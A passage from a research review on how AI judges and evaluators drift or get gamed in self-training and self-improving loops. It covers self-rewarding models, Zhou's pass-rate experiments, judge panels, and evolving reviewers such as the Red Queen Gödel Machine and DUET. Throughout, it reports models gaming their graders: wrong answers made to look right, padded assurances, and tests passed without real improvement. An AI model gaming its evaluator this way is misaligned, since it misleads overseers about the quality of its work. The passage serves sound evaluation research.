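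After two such rounds, the judge agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. Most of the improvement came earlier, when the human grading examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the referee, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts showed the same trend. The model improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning. Its answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues left open whether some of the gain was reward hacking.

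These experiments measured how often the judge agreed with people about which of two answers was better, which can't rule out erosion. A judge that added a point to every grade would still rank the answers the same way, so it would agree with people exactly as often as before. The test answers also came from an existing human-ranked dataset, not from the model being trained, so the measure would miss any new kind of bad answer the model had learned to write.

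A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), added a third role in which the same model judges its own gradings, and trained the judge on the result. Over two rounds, the judge's mean grade on a set of validation prompts rose from 4.1 to above 4.7. In its third role, the model came to prefer the higher of two grades nearly every time. The paper points out that new grades such as 4.75 and 4.9 distinguish good answers more finely. That is a reasonable defence if the grades are only used to rank answers, but in a loop with a pass mark of 4.5, the same shift could pass a lot of work that the old judge would have failed.

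According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), this method clearly beat plain self-rewarding in agreement with GPT-4 and human evaluators, although its improvements slowed in later rounds. One reason such loops stall, according to *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), is that the model's best and worst answers grow more alike until the difference between them no longer provides a training signal. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a loop whose reward is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. These guarantees do not cover a judge that grades answers against a rubric.

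### Score inflation without any training

A judge's standard can also shift while its weights stay fixed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. One copy of the model graded each draft and suggested changes, and another copy, given the same rubric, rewrote it. Three human annotators per essay also graded the drafts with that rubric, and no annotator saw two drafts from the same sequence.

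The judge's grades rose well above the human grades, which fell in the last rounds. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave grades close to the human ones. So the same model graded the same essay higher when it could see the earlier conversation. This counts as evaluator drift, even though the model and the rubric did not change.

The gap between the judge's grades and the humans' depended most on whether the writer and the judge saw the same history. It was obvious when both saw the same number of earlier rounds, but no longer statistically significant when one saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that shared context leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. The judge and the humans both saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human grades for its essays recovered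 by the later rounds.

Coding agents show a similar pattern when their feedback comes from running the code. An earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), found that 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU code improved the measured score without improving performance on the real task, compared with 46.8% for a set of algorithm problems. These are cases of gaming a test, since no judge model was involved.

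### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a self-training loop on questions with checkable answers, so that real gains could be told from apparent ones. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each round had three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
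2. The same model graded each answer from 0 to 1 as a reference-free judge, which means that it saw the question and the answer but not the correct solution. A grade of at least 0.5 was a pass.
3. Training pushed the model toward answers that had passed and away from answers to the same question that had failed.

A hidden check compared each final answer with the correct one from the dataset. The judge never received the result, and training never used it.

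Zhou also deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by requiring it to reply in a short fixed format with its extended reasoning switched off. It got only 21% of the test questions right, compared with 84% on a related set of problems with reasoning on. Suppressing the reasoning provided many wrong answers for the experiment without changing the task or the judge.

After two rounds, the pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In three runs of five rounds each, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

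More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the untrained judge already passed 65% of wrong answers. Training then removed most of the judge's limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates fell from 0.31 to 0.06. By the end, about 79% of the answers that passed were wrong, compared with about 80% of all answers, so a pass gave almost no information about whether an answer was right.

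How large can the gap get? The share of sound work, $a$, is here the model's accuracy. Subtracting it from the formula for the pass rate $p$ gives

$$p - a = (1 - a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,(1 - \mathrm{TPR}) \;\le\; (1 - a)\,\mathrm{FPR} \;\le\; 1 - a.$$

The first term is the wrong answers that pass, and the second is the right answers that fail. The gap reaches its maximum of $1 - a$ when every answer passes.

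In this form, the bound is true by arithmetic because no pass rate can exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The first empirical claim is that training leaves accuracy about the same, which would let the untrained model's accuracy predict the ceiling. The second is that loops come close to the ceiling when accuracy is low.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
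|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, short answers | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B model, short answers | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B model, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the third row, the judge still passed 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers to pass. If such a system later moves to harder work and its accuracy drops, the same judge will pass many more wrong answers.

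### Did the judge get easier?

Because the model in this loop is also the judge, the pass rate could have risen because the judge's standards eroded. Zhou tested this by freezing the untrained judge and having it grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, the frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89. It rose from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8B model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14B model. The number of wrong answers barely changed.

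The judge was frozen, so the answers must have changed. Training had taught the model to write wrong answers that looked right. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were also shorter on average than those that had passed before, so padding does not explain the result.

The inflation is gaming, so freezing the evaluator would not have prevented it, and rescoring old submissions would not have revealed it. But the control does not show that the live judge stayed the same. Testing that would require the trained judge to grade the untrained model's answers.

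Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that systems and evaluators that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots. Zhou's control suggests that mutual adaptation isn't necessary, since a blind spot the judge had from the start was enough.

Zhou tested whether this kind of training inflates grades regardless of what it rewards, by keeping the algorithm and data the same but rewarding exact matches with the correct answer. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. Rewarding the judge's verdict instead raised the pass rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat, so the inflation came from the reward. The small gain under perfect feedback also shows that this model, with its reasoning suppressed, had little room to improve. A system with more room might take longer to start gaining passes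 without gaining accuracy.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

A second judge may not expose the trick, because it also worked on judges that had played no part in the training. When Zhou gave the same answers to judges from other model families, the false-positive rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57 for a Llama judge and from 0.76 to 0.92 for a Gemma judge. It rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for a 14B Qwen judge, which is more than three times the size of the model that wrote the answers.

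A panel of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges passed an answer only if all three accepted it. In one run, it passed 55% of the wrong answers and rejected about 36% of the correct ones. Over three runs, it passed 65% of the wrong answers on average. The panel was barely stricter than its strictest member. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, it would have passed 47% of the wrong answers.

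Zhou attributes this to all three judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to pass a wrong answer when it looks more plausible, so is any panel in which an extra vote to pass can never turn a pass into a failure. Unanimity, majority vote and most other sensible rules meet this condition. Training makes answers look more plausible, so the false-positive rate rises under all of these rules.

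Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, which had no role in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers after training, up from 56%, because the model had learned to exploit weaknesses that all the judges shared.

### Making the judge commit to its own answer

The ordinary judge's instructions already told it to solve the problem independently if it had no answer key. Zhou also tried stricter instructions, which told the judge to work out the solution before grading and to reject the answer when uncertain. With these instructions, the judge still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers.

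Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing it with the submitted one, and counted a pass only if the two matched. The judge's false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could still see the submitted answer. The same method reduced a Llama judge's rate to 3.5%. When the Qwen judge had to solve the problem without seeing the submission, it passed 1.2% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones on the full test set.

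The reason is simple. A judge that works independently can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the system got wrong. Here $s$ was 0.93, which puts the ceiling at 0.07. The judge that passed 71.9% was far above this, so it can't have been working independently. Zhou concludes that the submitted answer had anchored it.

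Anchoring may not explain all of the improvement. The rule for passing also changed, from the judge's opinion to a match between two answers. In a later run with a Gemma model, the judge that solved the problems also had its reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary judge could write only 256. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the judge reason and write more.

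The remedy also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, the solving judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy stayed flat, but its score no longer falsely indicated improvement.

All this requires tasks with a single answer that a program can compare. An essay, a research plan or a safety review has no such answer, and Zhou leaves those cases to future work. The judge must also be able to solve the task. Zhou tested this on recent programming problems, where a 1.7B model wrote 16 programs for each problem and a judge selected one as the best. With the 1.7B model as its own judge, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of programs that worked was 0.588. Making the judge commit to its own solution first raised the gap to 0.637, because its solutions were mostly wrong. Committing first lowered the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B judge, and a 14B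 judge that committed first did no better than the 8B judge.

In the mathematics experiment, the system was not allowed to reason, but its judge could solve 93% of the problems. A system working at the limit of its ability could not judge its own work that well. If it could solve only 30% of the problems it got wrong the first time, the ceiling on its false-positive rate would be 0.70, which offers little protection.

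### Real improvement followed by collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a similar setup and at first got nearly the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K and used the same model as the judge. The reward was the log probability that the judge answered "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when they rewarded answers for matching the correct solution.

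Unlike Zhou's model, this one could write out its working, so it had a lot of room for real improvement. In that situation, training on the verdicts of a judge that is right more often than not can evidently improve a model a lot.

Training then continued far past the point where accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeated their final answer many times, and contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The curve for fixed reward models is similar but less dramatic. The result also shows a weakness in using Zhou's ceiling as a forecast. At 90% accuracy, the ceiling would have put the largest possible gap at 0.10, but that figure assumes accuracy stays constant, and here accuracy fell.

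Accuracy was similar whether the judge changed along with the system or was a frozen copy. Averaging the verdicts of four different models smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse, which agrees with Zhou's result for panels, although the voting rule was different.

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the decline in accuracy by showing the judge the correct answers to some of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers to 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when it saw 1%. They suggest that these questions anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

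It is surprising that 1% is enough, since a trick that works on the other 99% should still raise the total reward. The logarithmic reward may partly explain this. Suppose that on an ordinary question, the trick raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. On a question where the judge can see the correct answer, a wrong answer might lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.001, which subtracts about 6.8. One such question would then outweigh about 70 ordinary ones. A loop that only counts passes and failures would not penalize wrong answers so heavily, so 1% may not be enough there.

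### Majority votes as verdicts

A model can also produce verdicts by majority vote, without grading any answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) studies a method in which the model answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. Training then rewards answers that agree with it. This should help as long as the majority is right more often than a single attempt.

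A model's answers can agree more often without becoming more correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example from a 3B model trained on science questions. After 846 steps, the model gave 0 as its final answer to two unrelated questions, one about a sugar solution and one about a turning wheel. Its working contained the correct answers, including 68.4 grams of sugar, but every attempt ended in 0, so the attempts agreed and earned the full reward.

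Here the standard had changed. An early vote might have accepted 68.4 grams, while the later vote would reject it and accept 0. Rescoring old answers with the new vote would reveal this change immediately, but would not do the same for the inflation in Zhou's experiment.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting on three Qwen models, and finds that training stays stable in a variant that also uses reworded questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says the field has no settled account of when such training works. Some of the reported gains may come from test questions the model had already seen, or from rewards that have little to do with correctness.

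### Where the effect was weak or absent

Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both system and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The other two runs showed no inflation, so chance plays a large part, and a single run without inflation is weak evidence that a loop is safe. Inflation was also weaker with Llama-3.1-8B. That judge passed only 13% of the model's wrong answers at the start, so training had fewer accepted errors to reinforce.

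The size of the gap depends more on how often the system is wrong and how many of those errors the judge accepts than on how hard the questions are. On difficult competition problems, the untrained 4B model with reasoning enabled was right 64% of the time, and the gap was only 0.086.

Larger models might judge better, or they might write more convincing errors. Size helped little among Zhou's models, where the final gap was 0.64 for the smallest (1.7 billion parameters) and 0.53 for the largest (14 billion). Rentschler and Roberts trained only models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer. Both studies worked mostly with school mathematics, where one comparison with the correct answer shows that a convincing answer is wrong.

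## Experiments in which the evaluator is improved along with the system

In the self-training experiments, the judge either changed as a side effect of training or stayed frozen while the system learned its weak points. Other researchers deliberately try to improve the evaluator. They argue that a self-improving system can only get as good as the test that selects its changes. In a July 2026 blog post about their Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues compare such a system to a student who studies for only one exam and stops once they ace it.

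In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues kept the same reviewer model for a whole search, and the paper-writing agent ended up with all 75 of its validation papers accepted. After that, no new version of the agent could score higher, even if its papers were better.

Some tasks, such as writing papers, have no fixed test. Human accept-or-reject decisions can be used to test a paper reviewer, but no existing test can score a new paper correctly, so a model has to judge it. Judging gets harder as the writer improves. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weak agent often fails in obvious ways, while a stronger one produces plausible work whose errors take closer inspection to find.

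The main risk is that the system and its evaluator come to make the same mistakes, and nothing inside the loop reveals them. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists such shared errors among the limits of its method. Exposing them requires evidence from outside the loop, and the experiments differ mostly in where that evidence comes from.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a reviewer

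The Red Queen Gödel Machine, first posted in June 2026 and since revised, searches over versions of a shared workspace. Each version contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge the work, and a meta-agent that edits the workspace to make new versions. The meta-agent can change almost everything except the code that runs the search and records the scores. The search works like this:

1. One frozen evaluator judges all the work in an epoch.
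2. Meanwhile, the meta-agent's edits produce challengers. The search scores them on an anchor set, such as papers with human accept-or-reject decisions, Olympiad proofs with human grades, or code patches known to pass or fail.
3. At the end of the epoch, the search compares the incumbent with the challengers. A challenger takes over only if it has a strictly better score.
4. After a replacement, the search erases every record that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the work itself and rescores it when needed.
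5. Optionally, the search collects outputs that the old evaluator had accepted into an adversarial pool, and rewards the next evaluators for rejecting them.

The score in step 3 is a deliberately low but plausible estimate of an evaluator's true accuracy. If the evaluator has been right $S$ times and wrong $F$ times on the anchor set, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta$(1+S, 1+F)$ distribution. For example, an evaluator with 8 correct verdicts out of 10 scores about 0.53, while one with 75 out of 100 scores about 0.67. The second scores higher despite its lower raw accuracy because its score is based on more verdicts.

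Erasing the old scores matters because they come from a different standard. In a control run that kept them, the ranking of agents barely changed after an evaluator was replaced, and replacements eventually stopped as outdated evidence piled up. Rescoring takes a lot of computation, so the system allows replacements only at checkpoints that are increasingly far apart. If each gap is twice the last, a search with $B$ evaluations has to rescore at most $2B$ records in total. Allowing a replacement after every evaluation could require rescoring a number of records proportional to $B^2$.

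### What the replacement rule guarantees

Let $Q(e)$ be the exact score of evaluator $e$ on the whole anchor set. The search usually has only an estimate $b(e)$, based on part of the set. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the exact score and the search picks the candidate with the highest estimate, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge b(\text{new}) - \eta \ge b(\text{old}) - \eta \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta.$$

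So one replacement can lower the exact score by at most $2\eta$. Applying this bound to a chain of $k$ replacements gives

$$Q(e_k) \ge Q(e_0) - 2k\eta.$$

With $\eta = 0.02$, eleven replacements could in principle add up to a loss of 0.44, even though each one looked like an improvement. A gate that compares each new evaluator only with its predecessor has the same problem.

The worst case occurs only if the search overestimates each evaluator when it takes over and underestimates it at the next checkpoint. Iacob and colleagues also prove that the winner is within $2\eta$ of the best candidate in the comparison, not just the incumbent. This gives a better bound if the original evaluator stays eligible, because the total loss is then at most $2\eta$, however many replacements there have been. Displaced evaluators can evidently return, since one run made 11 replacements using only 8 distinct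 reviewers. More anchor evidence shrinks $\eta$, and if the search scores every candidate on the full anchor set, $Q$ rises at each replacement.

However, a higher $Q$ does not rule out erosion. On an anchor set that is half sound and half unsound, accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and one minus the false-positive rate. Suppose a challenger raises the true-positive rate from 0.80 to 0.95 and the false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.20. Its accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.875, so it wins, even though it accepts twice as much unsound work. In the invented batch of 300 sound and 700 unsound submissions, the unsound share of accepted work would rise from 23% to 33%. A gate could prevent this by requiring that neither error rate increase, but it would also reject some challengers whose trade-off between the two errors is worthwhile.

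The adversarial pool changes what the gate measures. With a pool, the score becomes

$$Q_P = \tfrac{1}{2}p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}r_P,$$

where $p_+$ is the share of sound anchor items accepted, $p_-$ is the share of unsound ones rejected, and $r_P$ is the share of the pool rejected. An evaluator that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so neither extreme is attractive. But the pool changes from one replacement to the next, so scores before and after no longer measure quite the same thing. The guarantee loses a further term, equal to the largest change in any evaluator's score that the new pool could cause.

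The pool also has no labels. It contains whatever the old evaluator accepted, and the rule treats all of it as work that should have failed. If some of it was sound, the rule rewards the next evaluator for rejecting sound work.

### A better coder, but not a stricter reviewer

The revised paper's main result is on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. The baseline and the Red Queen system both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort as the coder. The baseline improved the coder using only the benchmark's tests, while the Red Queen system also used an evolving code reviewer. The Red Queen system's best coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline's best coder and 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra in a standard harness.

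The held-out set had only 28 tasks, so the difference is 23 tasks against 21. The direction was the same at higher reasoning effort, but that comparison used the same 28 tasks. On Polyglot, an easier coding benchmark with 166 held-out tasks, the Red Queen coder passed 71.7% and the baseline 69.9%, a difference of about three tasks. The Red Queen search on Polyglot used fewer tokens than the baseline, by a factor of 1.35 to 1.72. On DeepSWE, it used 587 million tokens to reach the winning coder, while the baseline found its best coder at 429 million and nothing better in the rest of its run.

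The reviewer's contribution is also unclear. The winning coder appeared after 3 of the 11 replacements, and those three reviewers accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged, so they provided almost no information about which patches worked. Each had beaten its predecessor on the anchor set, but a gate that requires only improvement can install a series of poor reviewers when the original is very poor.

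The improvement may instead have come from shared code. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that both the coder and the reviewer used, so work on the reviewer could have helped the coder directly. The improvement could also be due to chance, since there was only one search of each kind.

Only the last reviewer separated good patches from bad ones to a useful degree. On 337 patches that both it and an earlier reviewer judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But this drift toward strictness also excluded many sound patches. The last reviewer accepted only 47% of the working patches, while its predecessors accepted 89%.

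The adversarial pool may be part of the reason. About 88% of the patches that the earlier reviewers judged had passed their tests, and those reviewers accepted nearly everything. The paper does not describe filtering the pool by test results. Without such filtering, most of the pool would have been working code, and the next reviewers would have been rewarded for rejecting it.

The best-replicated comparison changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. An agent wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the search added larger obstacles over time. The held-out test was to write reward functions for jumping. All five searches with the changing tasks produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five with the original walking task. This supports raising the difficulty during a search but provides little evidence about replacing a judge.

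### Papers and proofs, where a model has to judge

Writing papers is a better test of the case for evolving evaluators because unit tests can't check a paper's quality. In the fixed-evaluator search, the best reviewer was 88% accurate on held-out papers with human decisions. It was also more lenient toward AI-written papers, accepting 64% to 86% of them, compared with 45% of human-written papers.

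Iacob and colleagues then used the adversarial pool to find a harsher reviewer. The winning reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the papers by the Red Queen writers, and it predicted the human decisions with 80% accuracy. They describe it as equally strict on human and AI work, but it accepted only 10% of the papers by the baseline's writer, so its acceptance rates were similar only for human papers and those by writers from its own system.

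Equal acceptance rates also don't show that the reviewer applied equal standards. That would require knowing how good the papers were, and no human expert graded the AI-written ones. If those were mostly worse than the others, a reviewer that accepted both kinds equally often would be too lenient on them, and if they were better, it would be too harsh.

The test set had 50 papers that people had accepted and 50 that they had rejected, so both error rates can be calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates. In the table, the human decisions count as correct, and code that passes the tests counts as sound.

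| Evaluator | Sound work accepted (TPR) | Unsound work accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper reviewer before hardening | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Paper reviewer after hardening | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Earlier code reviewers | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Last code reviewer | 0.47 | 0.19 |

In both domains, the change reduced wrongful acceptances and increased wrongful rejections. For papers, it stopped three wrongful acceptances and caused seven wrongful rejections. The accuracy figure alone does not show this trade-off, which may be a good one when a writer produces papers in bulk and most are unsound.

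The writers improved too, according to a panel of four model reviewers. The panel accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of the papers by the baseline's writer. The panel included the system's own hardened reviewer. Without that reviewer, the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%, so the gain does not depend on its vote.

The Red Queen result depends on models judging models. The writers and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, and in Zhou's panels even judges from different model families could share a tendency to accept plausible errors. Much of the higher average comes from the most lenient reviewer, which accepted 86% of the Red Queen papers, while the strictest accepted 5%.

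The baseline was also weak. Its writer learned from a frozen, hand-written reviewer prompt, taken from an earlier project on automated research, which accepted 13% of human-written papers and 1% of the baseline writer's. A writer can't learn which changes help from a reviewer that rejects nearly everything. In the ablation described earlier, the frozen reviewer had the opposite problem and accepted everything. Both cases show that a badly set acceptance threshold can ruin a search, but neither shows that a good frozen reviewer would do worse than an evolving one.

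The proof-writing results are more mixed. Three model graders each scored proofs of 20 Olympiad problems, giving each proof a mark out of 7. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a static pipeline that people had designed for these problems. But only 48.3% of its grades were full marks, compared with 55.0% for the static pipeline. The standard errors are about 6 percentage points, so neither prover is clearly better.

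All three graders gave the static pipeline full credit on 11 of the 20 problems. For the Red Queen prover, the two outside graders gave full credit on 8 and 9 problems, while the grader that had evolved alongside it gave full credit on 12. Without that grader's scores, the advantage disappears, with means of 4.03 and 4.08.

This could mean that the system and its evaluator had started to share an error. It could also mean that the evolved grader was better at recognising good proofs, and it did agree with human graders more often than the other graders did on the anchor benchmark. But those human grades were for other systems' proofs. A few mathematicians could settle the question by marking the disputed proofs.

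### Evolving an evaluator without labelled anchors

Labelled examples are expensive, and for a new kind of task there may be none. *Verify by Doing* instead uses evidence from the task itself. An Actor does the work, and an Evaluator uses tools to check what happened, for example by reading the cells of a spreadsheet instead of just checking that the right headings exist. The underlying model's weights stay fixed, and only the instructions, checks and skills around it change.

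In each of three rounds, the Actor makes two attempts. If an editor model has proposed a new Evaluator, the old and new versions inspect the same outputs and write reports. A fixed reviewer model compares the two reports in both orders and adopts the new Evaluator only if its report wins both times. A proposed Actor must pass a separate test in which its own new output beats the alternatives. Without this test, the new Actor could get credit for a good output from an earlier round that a better Evaluator had found.

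Lin and colleagues tested this on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflow tasks, with three runs of each method.

| Method | Tasks passed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 1.6 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2% | 2.1 |
| Evolving Actor, frozen Evaluator | 35.4% | 1.8 |
| Evolving Actor and Evaluator | 37.0% | 1.9 |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 0.9 |

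Evolving the Evaluator added 1.6 percentage points, which is less than the spread between runs. The gains were also small on a banking benchmark (49.5% against 47.1%) and a set of professional documents (82.4% against 81.1%). Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from making more attempts, inspecting them properly and improving the Actor.

In a cleaner test, the Evaluator chose from a fixed pool of six outputs for each task. The evolved Evaluators' picks passed 4.6 percentage points more often than the initial Evaluator's. Better outputs can't explain the difference, because all the Evaluators chose from the same pools. This is evidence that an evaluator can improve without labelled examples, at least over a few rounds.

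The loop still accepted 10.7% of the Actor changes that made the output worse. About 22% of all the changes it accepted were harmful, excluding ties. In one finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output. The reviewer could also miss such a mistake, because it judges how well each report supports its findings, and a model can support a wrong finding convincingly.

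Lin and colleagues also ran a version of the Red Queen system without labelled anchors, which passed 33.7% of the tasks. This is not a fair test of the original design, which depends on its anchors. Because both methods reset after each task, *Verify by Doing* also cannot show what happens to an evaluator that keeps revising itself for months. An error rate of 11% per harmful change may become serious over three hundred rounds, even if it is tolerable over three.

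### When the system improves but its grader does not

DUET runs for longer and applies what it learns on one task to later ones. It improves a solver's prompt in one round and a grader's prompt in the next. In each round, an update agent reads the solver's work and the grader's comments, then makes a small edit to the prompt. These edits use no reference answers, although in the main experiments a labelled validation set determines when to stop and which version to keep.

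On a benchmark of financial questions, the solver's score rose from 92.8% to 96.5%, while the better of two methods with a fixed grader reached 94.4%. Gao and colleagues also tested the grader on pairs of answers, checking whether it gave the higher score to the answer that the benchmark's reference evaluator rated better. The grader's agreement with the reference evaluator rose from 67.9% to 75.0% on the financial questions and from 68.4% to 78.5% on professional documents, but barely changed on two other benchmarks.

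One comparison supports improving the solver and the grader together. When Gao and colleagues kept the solver fixed and revised only the grader, the grader's agreement rose by less than one percentage point. They suggest that a changing solver keeps exposing the grader to new kinds of mistakes.

DUET normally revisits tasks whose scores have recently changed a lot. When it went through the tasks in order instead, the grader's agreement ended at 62.7%, below where it had started. The solver still improved, reaching 95.9%, more than with either fixed-grader method, so anyone who looked only at the solver's results would have missed the grader's decline.

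A worse grader may still train a better solver because the update agent is instructed to check the grader's comments against the actual work and to search the web for good practices. Much of the solver's improvement may therefore come from sources other than the grader. This weakens the argument that DUET's gains over fixed-grader methods come from the evolving grader.

As with the self-rewarding models, measuring agreement on pairs would miss a grader that became more generous to every answer.

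### Learning from wrongly accepted work

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) uses a program as the evaluator instead of a model's opinion. For each task, the system reads the instructions, creates examples of correct and incorrect results, including near misses, and writes a checker that distinguishes the correct from the incorrect. The checker stays fixed while an agent's workflow evolves, and the system may revise the checker only between runs.

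The main study used 30 tasks that involved organising and editing files. With a weaker model doing the work, the number of tasks that passed the benchmark's own checker rose from 6 to 18, so the home-made checkers gave useful guidance. However, the home-made checkers passed 21 tasks, three of them wrongly. One of those three required placeholders in eight empty folders, but its checker had inspected only five.

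These numbers are also a small example of how selection can find an evaluator's gaps. Before the workflows evolved, the checkers passed 2 of the 24 unsound results, or 8%. Afterwards they passed 3 of 12, or 25%. The checkers had not changed, but the search had kept selecting for results they would accept. With so few cases, the change could be due to chance.

VeriEvolve repairs a checker by comparing the wrongly accepted result with a correct one from a stronger model. It turns the differences into new test cases and revises the checker. The new version must handle those cases correctly and give the same verdicts as the old version on all earlier test cases. These repairs removed all three false passes, and the weaker model then found a correct solution in the folder task.

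The benchmark's checker, not the system itself, identified the three false passes, and it had also confirmed that the stronger model's results were correct. Li and colleagues considered a method that needs no outside checker: flagging any accepted result that differs from the stronger model's. This would have caught all three false passes but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results, a false-alarm rate of 56%. Tasks often have several correct solutions, so disagreement between models is weak evidence of an error.

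VeriEvolve's repairs also push its checkers only toward strictness, because they begin when a checker accepts something it should have rejected. Across 122 distinct results, the original checkers wrongly accepted 3 of 75 unsound ones and wrongly rejected 6 of 47 sound ones. Wrongful rejections were more common, but the repair process has no step for finding them.

### What to hold fixed

Each of these systems keeps something fixed. The Red Queen system keeps the anchor set and the scoring code fixed. *Verify by Doing* does the same with the task requirements, the reviewer and the rules for accepting changes. VeriEvolve keeps its earlier verdicts fixed, with an outside checker in the background. DUET constrains its grader the least during updates, and it is also the system in which a grader ended up worse than it began. Supporters of fixed and evolving evaluators therefore disagree mostly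 about which part to keep fixed.

A fixed evaluator judges the work directly, which keeps scores comparable but leaves the test open to gaming. An anchored evaluator can learn about new kinds of work, but is itself judged by a fixed component, the anchor, that it can't rewrite. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) uses a similar arrangement for evaluation metrics that evolve with an agent's skills. According to Iacob and colleagues, the paper shows that the anchor keeps the metric reliable.

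Moving the fixed part up a level still leaves a ceiling. An evaluator that agrees perfectly with the anchor labels can learn nothing more from them, and it inherits any mistakes they contain. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this and want to use the anchor as a guardrail, while adding other objectives, such as the adversarial pool, to improve the evaluator further. But the further an objective goes beyond the labels, the less useful the labels are for checking whether it is right. For example, the human decisions can be used to measure the hardened reviewer's loss of four percentage points of accuracy on human-written papers, but not to check whether it became fairer to AI-written ones.

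The anchor also becomes outdated as the system's work changes, so someone would have to label a sample of new outputs in each epoch to check whether the evaluator still judges them well. Tests can easily do this for code. The DeepSWE run included such a check after the search, and reviewers with better anchor scores could still accept almost every failing patch. Papers and proofs require expert labels, and none of these studies had experts grade the system's own outputs.

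A stronger comparison would run searches with fixed and evolving evaluators several times each, for long enough that drift could accumulate. The fixed evaluator would be a good one, not one that accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing. People outside the loop would grade outputs from the beginning, middle and end of each run without knowing which system had produced them. If the system with the evolving evaluator did better under those conditions, that would be much stronger evidence in its favor than two extra coding tasks. If the evolving evaluator's scores rose but the human grades did not, the system and its evaluator would probably have adapted to each other without improving the outputs.

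## Audits of agents that rewrite their own code

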